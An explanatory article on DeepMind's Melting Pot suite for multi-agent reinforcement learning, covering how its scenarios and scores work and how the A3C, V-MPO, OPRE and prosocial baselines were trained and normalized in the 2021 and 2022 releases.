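# How standard multi-agent reinforcement learning algorithms perform on Melting Pot

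## What Melting Pot tests and what its baselines are for

Melting Pot is a test suite for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. DeepMind released it in July 2021 and a much larger version in 2022. Researchers use it to test how well trained agents perform with others they did not encounter in training. With each version, the developers published baselines, which are reference results for a few standard learning algorithms.

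In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, to increase its return, which is the total reward over an episode (one play of the game from start to finish). For a single agent in a fixed world, a rising return is decent evidence of competence. With eight learners in the same world, the return is harder to interpret because each agent's environment includes the other agents, which are also adapting. A group can settle into habits that earn high returns only when its members play with each other.

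Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They ran the same two-player training experiment several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. In laser tag on a small map, pairs that had trained together earned a combined 30.44 points per episode, while pairs from separate runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where each agent saw less of what was happening, the loss was 71.7%. In an apple-gathering game it was 0.3%, presumably because the agents didn't need to coordinate.

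Researchers still run into the problem. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) starts from the observation that agents may fail to cooperate with agents trained by the same algorithm from a different seed, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) attributes such failures to arbitrary conventions that form during training. But in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), agents that each learned independently coped with new teammates about as well as agents that had trained with a rotating set of partners. A good training score therefore doesn't show whether agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners, so this has to be tested directly.

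### The test

In announcing *Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues distinguished two kinds of change between the laboratory and the world. The physical surroundings can change, as when a self-driving car meets different weather, and so can the behaviour of other individuals. Melting Pot keeps the physical surroundings the same and changes the other individuals.

The accompanying paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), defines a scenario as a substrate plus a background population. A substrate is the game world without its players, which includes the map, objects, rules and rewards. Researchers may train agents in it for as long as they like, by any method. The agents don't receive the rules. They see only a small window of pixels, which in most games covers 11 by 11 squares, mostly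 in front of them, and they have to work out the rest from experience.

After training, the researcher freezes the agents so that they stop learning, and puts them into scenarios. A scenario is the same substrate, but bots that the agents did not encounter in training fill some of the player slots. The trained agents are the focal population and the bots are the background population.

The designers also trained the bots with reinforcement learning, rewarding whatever would produce a particular character, such as a player that always picks "rock". For more complicated characters, such as a bot that cleans only while others are cleaning, they trained several simple behaviours and chained them together with short scripts. They then watched each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and discarded those that didn't behave as intended. Training a bot takes far less human labour than designing a new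 game, so a couple of dozen games could yield several times as many tests.

The main measure is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal players in an episode:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Here $N$ is the number of players, $R_i$ is the return of player $i$, $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, and $m$ is the number of focal players. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in the game and over which agents and bots fill the slots.

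In Clean Up, a seven-player game, players earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow only while a nearby river stays fairly clean, and cleaning it earns nothing. Suppose four focal agents collect 40, 0, 25 and 15 apples while three bots collect 60 each. The focal per-capita return is 80 / 4 = 20. This figure doesn't count the bots' 180 apples or show that one focal agent, perhaps the one that did the cleaning, collected none. A population can therefore score well by taking advantage of the bots. Leibo and colleagues propose secondary measures for anyone who cares about that, including the bots' average return and how evenly the bots share it.

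How many strangers should there be? The paper's example is a manufacturer of self-driving cars, who can't know in advance whether its cars will be a rarity on the road or the majority. Most scenarios accordingly come in one of two modes. In a resident scenario the focal agents are the majority: in one Clean Up test, four of them share the orchard with three bots that eat apples and never clean. In a visitor scenario they are the minority, as when three focal agents join four bots that clean the river and rarely eat. Resident scenarios mostly test whether a group's cooperation survives a few outsiders. Visitor scenarios often test whether a newcomer can pick up the local custom. (Some 2021 scenarios split the slots evenly.)

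The 2021 suite also has universalization scenarios, which contain no bots and instead fill every slot with copies of one trained agent. If a Clean Up agent never cleans, for example, seven copies of it will all go without food. Leibo and colleagues concede that a researcher could easily build this check into training, in which case it would no longer test generalization, but they kept it because it helps diagnose failures. The 2022 report describes only resident and visitor modes, and Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* repository no longer lists universalization among the things the suite measures.

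Alongside the test scores, the 2021 tables report a self-play score, labeled "S-P", which is the return that agents earn with the partners they trained with. In the Melting Pot baselines, these partners are separate networks that trained as a group, each with its own experience, whereas "self-play" often means that an agent plays against copies of itself. The difference matters whenever a group has divided up the work. If two of seven Clean Up agents do all the cleaning, the group may have a high self-play score, but seven copies of one of the other five will get nothing because none of them cleans.

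The same division of labour can fail in an ordinary scenario, because the protocol draws each focal player independently from the trained group. If two of the seven trained agents are cleaners, the chance that four draws include no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. In those episodes, no focal player would know to go to the river. Leibo and colleagues intend this because they want agents that can take on whatever role the situation needs.

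A scenario score and a self-play score are both returns in the same game, but they aren't directly comparable. For example, a visitor among altruists eats apples that other players made possible, so it may earn more than it did in training without showing any skill at playing with strangers. The tables therefore also give rough upper and lower reference scores for each scenario.

### The "in the Matrix" games

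Eight of the 21 substrates in the 2021 release, all with names ending in "in the Matrix", share one mechanism, and much of the evidence about cooperation comes from them. Players walk around a map and pick up items, and each kind of item stands for one choice in a classic two-player game. In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, which has eight players, green items stand for "cooperate" and red ones for "defect". Players can see what they are carrying but not what others are carrying, although they can watch what others pick up.

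An encounter happens when one player hits another with a beam. The game then converts each inventory into a mixed strategy, a set of weights on the possible choices. If a player carries $\rho_i$ items of kind $i$, the weight on that choice is its share of the total:

$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

Each player's reward is the average payoff over all pairings of choices, weighted by how much of each choice the two players carry. For the player who fired, this is $v_{\text{row}}^T A\, v_{\text{col}}$, where $A$ is the payoff matrix, and $v_{\text{row}}$ and $v_{\text{col}}$ hold the weights of the player who fired and the player who was hit, respectively.

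In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 4 for defecting on a cooperator, and 1 if both defect. Say player A carries three green items and one red, and fires at player B, who carries one green and three red. A's weights are 0.75 on cooperating and 0.25 on defecting; B's are the reverse. The rewards are:

- A: (0.75 × 0.25 × 3) + (0.75 × 0.75 × 0) + (0.25 × 0.25 × 4) + (0.25 × 0.75 × 1) = 1
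- B: (0.25 × 0.75 × 3) + (0.25 × 0.25 × 0) + (0.75 × 0.75 × 4) + (0.75 × 0.25 × 1) = 3

A has the lower reward, so it loses the encounter. It disappears for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, and its inventory resets to empty. B keeps its items and can look for another partner immediately. If the rewards had been equal, A would have won because it fired, and B would have disappeared.

The removal rule does more than keep the game moving. With these payoffs a player's reward simplifies to

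$$r_{\text{self}} = 1 + 3c_{\text{other}} - c_{\text{self}}$$

where $c$ is the share of cooperate items a player carries. The difference between A's reward and B's is then $4(c_B - c_A)$, which means that the more cooperative of two players always earns less and always sits out the next 200 steps. In the textbook game, cooperating with a defector costs one payoff. Here it also costs a fifth of the episode. Even two perfect cooperators, who earn 3 each, lose one of their number to the tie rule. The 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma scores therefore come from a game that is harsher on cooperators than its payoff matrix suggests.

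Other games in the family have the same mechanics but a different reward matrix. The table gives a player's reward for each pair of choices in three of these games.

| Game (first choice / second choice) | Both make first choice | First against second | Second against first | Both make second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Chicken (dove / hawk) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
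| Stag Hunt (stag / hare) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

*Pure Coordination in the Matrix* has three colours. Two players get a reward of 1 each if both carry only the same colour, and nothing if each carries only one colour and the colours differ, so any colour works as long as everybody picks it.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) changed these rules. Both players now leave after an encounter, for 50 steps in the eight-player versions and 5 steps in the new two-player versions, so removal no longer falls on the cooperator alone. But the payoff for defecting on a cooperator rose from 4 to 5. Players also start with one item of each kind instead of none, which rules out pure strategies. For example, a player who gathers four green items and no red ones is still only five-sixths a cooperator. Because of these changes, Prisoner's Dilemma returns from the 2021 and 2022 versions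 are not directly comparable.

### Two sets of published results

Melting Pot grew from 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios in its 2021 release to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios in its 2022 release. For each release, the developers trained three standard algorithms and tested them on the scenarios. Some versions of the algorithms learned from their own reward and others from the group's.

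A return of 20 apples is hard to interpret by itself, because it might be excellent in one scenario and below what random actions would earn in another. A baseline records what a known method gets under the same rules, which gives researchers a point of comparison and a score for new methods to beat. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organizers of a 2023 competition rescaled every entry against the best and worst of the 2022 baseline scores, so that anything above 1.0 had beaten the best baseline. Some researchers use the games but not the scores. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), for instance, uses three of the substrates to test, with its own measures, whether game characters behave in line with an assigned persona.

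Beating a baseline means more if the baseline was carefully tuned. Agapiou and colleagues did not tune each algorithm carefully or aim for the best attainable scores. They ask readers to treat the numbers as a "reasonable performance ballpark of off-the-shelf RL methods" and encourage researchers to run their own baselines. If a new algorithm slightly beats the published scores, the lead may come from a better idea or just from more tuning, and we can't determine which from the scores alone.

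## Training the agents: A3C, V-MPO, OPRE and shared reward

In both releases, the baseline agents have nearly the same network and go through the same training routine, so they differ mainly in their learning rule. A3C and V-MPO are general-purpose algorithms whose developers tested them on single-agent tasks, while OPRE was designed for games with several players. All three can train on an agent's own reward or on the average reward of its group.

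### The network and the training routine

In most games an agent's input is an image of 88 by 88 pixels. Two convolutional layers first scan the image with small learned filters. The first layer's filters are 8 pixels wide and move 8 pixels at a time, so each filter position covers exactly one square of the game world, which is also 8 pixels wide. The output then passes through two ordinary layers of 64 units and an LSTM (long short-term memory) with 128 units, which carries information from one step to the next. The agents need this memory because they see so little at once. For example, an agent that watched a co-player pick up three red items has to remember it when that co-player comes back into view.

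The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible action, and a value, which estimates the discounted reward still to come. Researchers call the part that picks actions the actor and the part that estimates value the critic.

Discounting multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. Both releases set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an apple, and one 200 steps away for 0.13. The test scores have no discount. An agent that perfectly optimized its training objective could therefore still miss the best possible score because it gives too little weight to later rewards, especially where the work comes long before the reward.

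For a game with $N$ players, Leibo and colleagues trained $N$ agents, each with its own network. All of them played in every episode, in randomly assigned slots, until each had taken a billion steps. Episodes usually lasted 1,000 steps, so each agent played about a million episodes with the same few partners.

### A3C

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). A3C is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it makes an action more likely if good returns followed it.

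Raw returns are a poor guide to which actions were good. In an orchard full of apples, almost anything an agent does will come before a high return. A3C therefore compares what happened with what the critic had predicted. The difference is the advantage:

$$\hat{A}_t = R_t - V(s_t), \qquad R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate for situation $s$, and $k$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead before it uses another estimate. In their Atari experiments, Mnih and colleagues updated the network after every five actions.

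Suppose a Clean Up agent's critic predicts a return of 2.0 from the current situation. Over the next five steps the agent picks one apple, on the third step, and the critic then predicts 1.8. The advantage is 0.99² × 1 + 0.99⁵ × 1.8 − 2.0, or about 0.69. The outcome was better than predicted, so the algorithm makes the agent's first action more likely in that situation.

The algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a loss with three terms:

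$$L = -\hat{A}_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; c\,\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big)^2 \;-\; \beta H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

The first term, the policy loss, raises the probability $\pi$ of an action with a positive advantage and lowers that of an action with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage (which the algorithm treats as a fixed number in this term). The second, the value loss, is the critic's squared prediction error. The third is an entropy bonus. Entropy, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the bonus rewards the agent for spreading probability across actions. Mnih and colleagues found that this stopped agents from settling too early on a mediocre policy. In Clean Up, for instance, an agent that soon stops going to the river will never learn whether cleaning increases its reward. The Melting Pot agents used $\beta = 0.003$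 in both releases, with $c = 0.5$ in 2021 and 1.0 in 2022.

"Asynchronous" refers to how the original A3C collected its data. Mnih and colleagues ran 16 copies of the agent on separate processor threads, each in its own copy of the game, and each agent updated a shared set of parameters whenever it was ready. Successive frames of one game look much alike, and networks learn badly from such repetitive data. Because the agents were in different situations at any moment, their combined data was more varied and learning was more stable.

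The Melting Pot agent no longer works this way. It uses a set-up like the one that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, proposed, in which the copies (actors) only play. They send their recorded experience to a central learner, which does all the updating on faster hardware. IMPALA processed data over 30 times faster than A3C did on a single machine. The drawback is a lag: by the time the learner gets to a recording, its policy $\pi$ may be several updates ahead of the policy $\mu$ that produced the recording. A correction called V-trace reweights each step by

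$$\rho_t = \min\left(\bar{\rho},\ \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid x_t)}\right)$$

where $x_t$ is what the agent observed and $\bar{\rho}$ is a cap that keeps a few unusual steps from dominating. If the actor took an action with probability 0.4 and the current policy would take it with probability 0.2, the step gets half its normal weight.

The other addition is a contrastive loss, which comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The network has to pick out what really came later from a line-up of wrong answers. It summarizes the past as a vector $c_t$ and each candidate observation as a vector $z$. A candidate's score for being the observation $k$ steps ahead is $f_k = \exp(z^\top W_k c_t)$, where $W_k$ is a learned matrix. The loss is

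$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\log\frac{f_k(\text{true future})}{\sum_{\text{all candidates}} f_k}$$

With one true answer and seven false ones, a network that guesses at random has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. If it assigns 90% probability to the true answer, the loss falls to 0.11. To do well, the network has to keep track of what connects one moment with a later one, such as where the other players were heading. The loss also gives the network something to learn from at every step, including during long stretches without reward. In the Melting Pot agent, it trains the LSTM's memory to tell nearby moments apart but doesn't change what the agent is trying to maximize. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) notes that the 2018 experiments had already paired this loss with A3C in 3D game environments, with promising results.

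By 2022 the agent had so little in common with the original A3C that Agapiou and colleagues renamed it ACB, for Actor-Critic Baseline. They say the old name had caused confusion. A researcher who implements A3C from the 2016 paper shouldn't expect to reproduce the "A3C" scores for Melting Pot.

### PopArt reward scaling

Advantages scale with rewards. If one game's rewards are 100 times as large as another's, its policy updates are 100 times as strong relative to the entropy bonus, which doesn't grow with the rewards. A bonus that keeps agents exploring in one game may be negligible in the other. Dividing the rewards by a number chosen in advance doesn't fix this, because the scale also changes during training as agents improve and collect more reward.

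PopArt adjusts the scale as training goes along. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced it and explains the name: "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, adapted it to actor-critic agents. The method keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns (this $\mu$ has nothing to do with the policy $\mu$ in V-trace). The critic predicts a normalized value $n$, which stands for an actual value of $\sigma n + \mu$, and the policy update uses the normalized advantage

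$$\frac{R_t - \mu}{\sigma} - n(s_t)$$

This creates a new difficulty. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, the same normalized output stands for a different actual value, so every improvement in the statistics would spoil the critic's existing predictions. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights $w$ and offset $b$ of the critic's last layer at the same moment:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

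Say the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 5, and the critic outputs 0.4, which stands for 5 × 0.4 + 10 = 12. New data then move the mean to 11 and the standard deviation to 8. After the adjustment the critic outputs 0.125, and 8 × 0.125 + 11 is still 12.

Hessel and colleagues trained a single agent on 57 Atari games at once, with the games' original scores as rewards. PopArt raised its median score from 0.3% to 107.0% of human performance, on a scale where random play is 0%. The gain in Melting Pot could well be much smaller, because each agent learns only one game and doesn't have to divide its network between games with large rewards and games with small ones. According to Agapiou and colleagues, PopArt allows the same settings to be used for every substrate. Only V-MPO had PopArt in 2021, but all the agents had it in 2022, which may explain part of the change in their ranking.

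### V-MPO

V-MPO is an on-policy version of "maximum a posteriori policy optimization", and the V refers to its use of a value function. Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues developed it in *V-MPO* (2019) as an alternative to policy gradients, which can be noisy and usually need a carefully tuned entropy bonus. A3C moves its policy directly along the gradient, whereas V-MPO first selects which recent actions the agent should imitate and then moves the policy part of the way towards them.

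A frozen copy of the network, called the target network, plays and collects a batch of experience. In the 2022 baselines, the learner refreshed this copy every 10 updates. The algorithm computes an advantage for each action in the batch, much as A3C does, and discards the half with the lowest advantages. Song and colleagues found that discarding these actions improved learning substantially.

Each of the remaining actions gets a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage:

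$$\psi(s,a) = \frac{\exp\left(\hat{A}(s,a)/\eta\right)}{\sum_{\text{top half}} \exp\left(\hat{A}/\eta\right)}$$

The number $\eta$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the best actions dominate. Take a batch of four actions with advantages 2, 1, 0 and −1. The last two drop out. The weights of the first two then depend on the temperature:

| Temperature $\eta$ | Weight of the action with advantage 2 | Weight of the action with advantage 1 |
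|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The policy loss is then $-\sum \psi(s,a)\log\pi(a \mid s)$, the same loss used to train a network to copy examples, with better examples weighted more heavily. Unlike A3C, V-MPO never directly lowers the probability of a bad action, which becomes less likely only because other actions become more likely.

Nobody has to choose the temperature by hand, because the algorithm learns it by minimizing a loss of its own:

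$$L_\eta = \eta\,\epsilon_\eta + \eta \log\left[\text{mean of } \exp\left(\hat{A}/\eta\right) \text{ over the top half}\right]$$

The constant $\epsilon_\eta$ limits how unequal the weights on the remaining actions can be. If nearly all the weight is on a few actions, minimizing this loss raises the temperature, which spreads the weight more evenly.

Finally, V-MPO limits how much the policy itself can change. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the frozen policy and the new one, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, should stay below a bound $\epsilon_\alpha$. A penalty enforces this, and its strength $\alpha$ rises while the divergence is above the bound and falls while it is below. The limit covers all the situations in the batch, including those whose actions the algorithm discarded. Without this limit, a simulated humanoid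 that had to run and jump over gaps learned poorly.

The evidence for V-MPO was strong but came entirely from single-agent tasks. When Song and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games at once, they tried 24 combinations of settings. All 24 runs scored higher than the best run of IMPALA with PopArt, even though IMPALA's settings had been adjusted automatically during training. Leibo and colleagues didn't tune anything in their 2021 Melting Pot experiments, which gives an advantage to algorithms that work well across a wide range of settings. The Atari and humanoid experiments couldn't test how V-MPO performs when co-players are also learning. Its small policy changes might help there, since each agent's partners would change slowly.

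### OPRE

Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *OPtions as REsponses*, designed OPRE for the problem that Melting Pot measures. Their main test, a forerunner of the "in the Matrix" games, was a game in which two players collect rock, paper or scissors items and then confront each other. To play it well, an agent must find out what its opponent is collecting and efficiently collect whatever beats it.

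An ordinary agent has trouble learning these skills separately. Suppose it collects a lot of rock and then loses to a player with paper. Every action that went into collecting rock has a negative advantage, even if the agent collected the rock very well. The agent should keep its rock-collecting skill and use it against someone else, but an agent with a single policy can't easily learn this. It may cycle through the three strategies without mastering the choice between them.

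OPRE's policy is a mixture of 16 smaller policies, called options, each of which can become a response to a certain kind of opponent. Three parts of the network select an option and estimate its value.

The critic works out what kind of opponent the agent is facing, and it is allowed to cheat. During training it receives the other players' observations, $x'$, which the agent itself can't see. From these it computes a weight $q(z \mid x')$ for each option $z$. It also estimates, from the agent's own history $x_{\le t}$, what the situation would be worth under each option, $c(x_{\le t}, z)$. Its overall estimate is the weighted sum:

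$$V = \sum_{z=1}^{16} q(z \mid x')\, c(x_{\le t}, z)$$

The weights have to help predict the agent's return, so the critic learns to group opponents by how they affect that return. Two rock players on different parts of the map may look different but need the same weights.

The options reuse these weights. If $\eta(a \mid x_{\le t}, z)$ is the probability of action $a$ under option $z$ (this $\eta$ is not V-MPO's temperature), the ideal policy for an agent that knew everything would be

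$$\pi(a \mid x_{\le t}, x') = \sum_{z} q(z \mid x')\,\eta(a \mid x_{\le t}, z)$$

The agent can't follow this policy in play because it doesn't have $x'$. It therefore has a second set of weights, $p(z \mid x_{\le t})$, which depend only on what it has seen itself, and acts on

$$\mu(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x_{\le t})\,\eta(a \mid x_{\le t}, z)$$

Training pulls $p$ towards $q$ by reducing the KL divergence between them. For example, with three options and an opponent who is collecting rock, the critic might put 0.9 on "collect paper" and 0.05 on each of the others. An agent with no information about the opponent puts a third on each, which gives a divergence of 0.70. If the agent has observed the opponent and puts 0.8 on "collect paper" and 0.1 on each of the others, the divergence is only 0.04. In effect, the agent learns to work out from its own view the right option, which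 the critic identifies in hindsight.

The split also solves the problem of an agent that collects rock well when rock was the wrong choice. The policy gradient trains only the options, while the value loss and the KL term train the choice among them. If the agent predicts its opponent wrongly, so that $p$ is far from $q$, the V-trace correction shrinks the update to the options. The mistake then mostly changes how the agent chooses among them. OPRE doesn't use the critic at test time, so it has no hidden information when it plays with Melting Pot's bots.

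Vezhnevets and colleagues tested whether this helped against opponents the agents hadn't trained with. For each type of agent, they trained six copies against each other, repeated this five times, and tested all 30 against bots that specialized in rock, paper or scissors. An ordinary actor-critic agent scored barely above zero, the score of random play. So did an agent without options whose critic could see the hidden information, which suggests that this information isn't enough by itself. OPRE scored clearly higher than both. In a recorded game against a rock bot, OPRE crossed the field, looked at where the rocks had been, switched to different options, and went to collect paper.

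The OPRE agent won most of its encounters but still earned much less than agents that had trained directly against the bots it faced. Its winning margins were small because training against other capable OPRE agents had made it cautious about committing to one item. A variant that also trained the options to maximize the acting policy's reward did better against opponents it had trained against and worse against new ones.

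The argument that OPRE should generalize to new opponents is that a stranger's strategy may be familiar even if its exact movements are not. If the agent can recognize that a player is collecting rock, it can use a response it already has, or blend several. This depends on having met a similar strategy in training. In rock-paper-scissors this happens almost automatically, since any strategy that becomes common gives the other agents a reason to adopt its counter. A Prisoner's Dilemma has no such cycle, so if every agent in the training group settles on defecting, OPRE may never see a reliable cooperator and learn how to respond to one.

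OPRE also faces more players in Melting Pot. Its original experiments had two or five, and some substrates have 16. In 2021 the critic received its summaries of all the co-players side by side. In 2022 it received their average, which loses information. For example, four players carrying only red items and four carrying only green have the same average inventory as eight players who carry half of each. Agapiou and colleagues think this probably limits OPRE in games with many players. OPRE's scores therefore partly reflect a makeshift extension, and a better way of combining the co-players' observations might raise them.

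### Training on shared reward

All three algorithms normally train each agent on its own reward. A prosocial agent trains on the average reward of its group:

$$r_i^{\text{prosocial}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Nothing else about the algorithm changes, and the agents still learn and act separately.

The change can turn a social dilemma into a game in which everyone wants the same thing. The table uses the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for two players.

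| Agent's choice | Partner's choice | Agent's own reward | Average of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

An agent that trains on its own reward gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. A prosocial agent, which trains on the average reward, loses 1 by defecting in both cases. The 2022 payoff of 5 for defecting on a cooperator raises the average for that pair of choices to 2.5, so a prosocial agent loses only 0.5 by defecting on a cooperator.

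In the third row, a prosocial agent prefers to cooperate even with a partner who defects, because the partner's 4 points count towards its own reward. In a test scenario the partner may be a bot, whose 4 points don't count towards the score.

Zero-sum games have no prosocial versions, because the average reward is always zero and the agents would have nothing to learn from.

Sharing reward has drawbacks even when everyone cooperates. The more obvious one is that it blurs credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to which rewards. In the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from cooperation to defection against a cooperator lowers the pair's total from 6 to 4. Each agent in the group then gets 0.25 less, but this loss is mixed in with the results of every other encounter on the map. In Clean Up, if the seven players' apple counts varied independently and equally,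 one agent's own collecting would account for only a seventh of the variation in the shared reward. PopArt can't fix this because it magnifies the signal and the noise together.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call such rewards spurious because they come from teammates' actions that the agent can't see. A critic can subtract only the reward it can predict, and an agent with a small window can't predict much of what the others are doing. The problem occurs even in simple games. Sunehag and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Claus and Boutilier in which two separate learners, with three actions each and no map, failed because neither could tell its teammate's exploration from chance.

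Although the shared reward is a noisy signal, it helps agents learn some useful actions that would otherwise earn them nothing. For example, if an agent cleans the river and the others pick seven extra apples as a result, the agent gets 0 from its own reward and 1 from the shared one.

Sunehag and colleagues also describe the "lazy agent", which stops contributing because its attempts get in the way of a more capable teammate. In their example, two football players are both rewarded for the number of goals their team scores. If one player scores with 30% of its shots and the other with 10%, the weaker player lowers the team's expected goals by 0.2 whenever it shoots instead of passing to the stronger one. The weaker player's shots therefore have a negative advantage, and it learns to stop shooting. It then never gets the practice that might have made it as good as its teammate. If it had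 been rewarded only for its own goals, shooting would have earned it 0.1 on average and passing nothing, so it would have kept shooting.

In their experiments, laziness appeared when a single learner controlled both players. Leibo and colleagues also use the term for their prosocial agents, although these agents learn separately. The football example still applies because it requires only a shared reward and one teammate who improves faster than the other.

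A lazy agent may barely lower the training score, because its capable teammate is always there. In Melting Pot's tests, however, the agents drawn for an episode may all be lazy. Sunehag and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the agents learn to split the team's value into a separate part for each player. The prosocial baselines don't include it, so their results are evidence about plain reward sharing, not about cooperative training methods in general.

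### The 2021 and 2022 set-ups

The two releases used the same three algorithms under different conditions.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Training per agent | 1 billion steps | 1 billion steps |
| Training runs per substrate | 1 | 3 |
| Agents trained per run | One per player | One per player; four or five in some two-player games |
| Settings | From the original papers, untuned | Limited tuning on some substrates |
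| Agents with PopArt | V-MPO only | All |
| Self-interested agents | A3C, V-MPO, OPRE | ACB, V-MPO, OPRE |
| Prosocial agents | A3C, V-MPO, OPRE | ACB, OPRE |
| Learning rate, A3C or ACB | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Learning rate, V-MPO | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| Learning rate, OPRE | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| How OPRE's critic combines co-players | Side by side | Averaged |
| Hardware for learning | GPU | TPU |

The 2021 results come from a single run per substrate, so a higher score could reflect a better algorithm or just a luckier group of agents. In experiments by Lanctot and colleagues, runs that differed only in their random seed produced incompatible partners, which suggests that luck could matter a good deal. Three runs are better but still give only a rough idea of how much results vary.

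Training extra agents in some two-player games also changes what the agents learn. In the 2022 two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, five agents trained together and each episode paired two of them. Each agent had four possible partners, so a private convention between two agents would have been less useful than in a fixed pair.

The untuned 2021 settings came from papers on other tasks, so they may not have suited Melting Pot equally well for all three algorithms. For 2022, Agapiou and colleagues had to recalibrate because they moved to new hardware, and V-MPO's learning rate ended up eight times as high as before. They chose settings based on how much reward a group earned in training and how much an agent earned when it trained directly on a test scenario. They didn't use the scores from ordinary testing. Some of the test bots still influenced the settings, because they were present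 when agents trained on test scenarios, but the agents under evaluation never trained with those bots.

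## Setting the reference scores: random agents and exploiters

In one Clean Up scenario, A3C agents visited a group of bots that clean the river and rarely eat. The visitors collected 91.5 apples each per episode, although A3C agents had collected none in training. This was little more than the 69.1 apples collected by agents that acted at random in the same scenario, and far less than the 722.6 collected by agents that had trained on the scenario itself. Leibo and colleagues published both kinds of reference score for every scenario with bots in the 2021 release.

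### The formula

The random agent picks each action with equal probability and ignores what it sees. Its return is meant as a rough floor.

The rough ceiling comes from an exploiter, an A3C agent that trains directly on one test scenario, including its bots, for up to a billion steps and learns only from its own reward. Melting Pot tests generalization by keeping the test bots out of training. The exploiter is deliberately exempt from this rule and has practised against those bots, so its return should be hard to beat.

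Leibo and colleagues then rescale the returns in each scenario:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $R$ is an agent's focal per-capita return, and $R_{\text{worst}}$ and $R_{\text{best}}$ are the lowest and highest returns of any agent in the comparison, including the random agent and the exploiter. The worst agent always scores 0 and the best scores 1.

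The formula scales each agent's return between the lowest and highest returns among the agents tested, whichever agents those come from. The score therefore shows how far an agent got from the random agent's return to the exploiter's only if those two were the worst and the best. Universalization scenarios and self-play have no exploiter, so a score of 1 there means only that the agent was the best of those tested. If all agents have the same return, the formula divides by zero, as in the universalization scenarios of the cooking games, where every agent got 0.

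The organizers of the 2023 contest first used the random and exploiter returns as the two ends of the scale. According to AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, a notice to participants, they then switched to the worst and best baselines to match the 2022 report. The two rules give the same scale only where the random agent is the worst baseline and the exploiter is the best.

### Three scenarios from the 2021 results

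The table gives the raw returns in three scenarios, with the normalized scores that follow from them.

| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, scenario 0: return | Score | King of the Hill, scenario 1: return | Score | Collaborative Cooking: Passable, scenario 0: return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 30.9 | 0.54 | −895.0 | 0.06 | 252.2 | 0.85 |
| OPRE | 28.2 | 0.49 | −942.4 | 0.03 | 230.6 | 0.65 |
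| V-MPO | 21.3 | 0.36 | 627.8 | 1.00 | 161.5 | 0.00 |
| Prosocial A3C | 5.7 | 0.07 | −990.0 | 0.00 | 252.7 | 0.86 |
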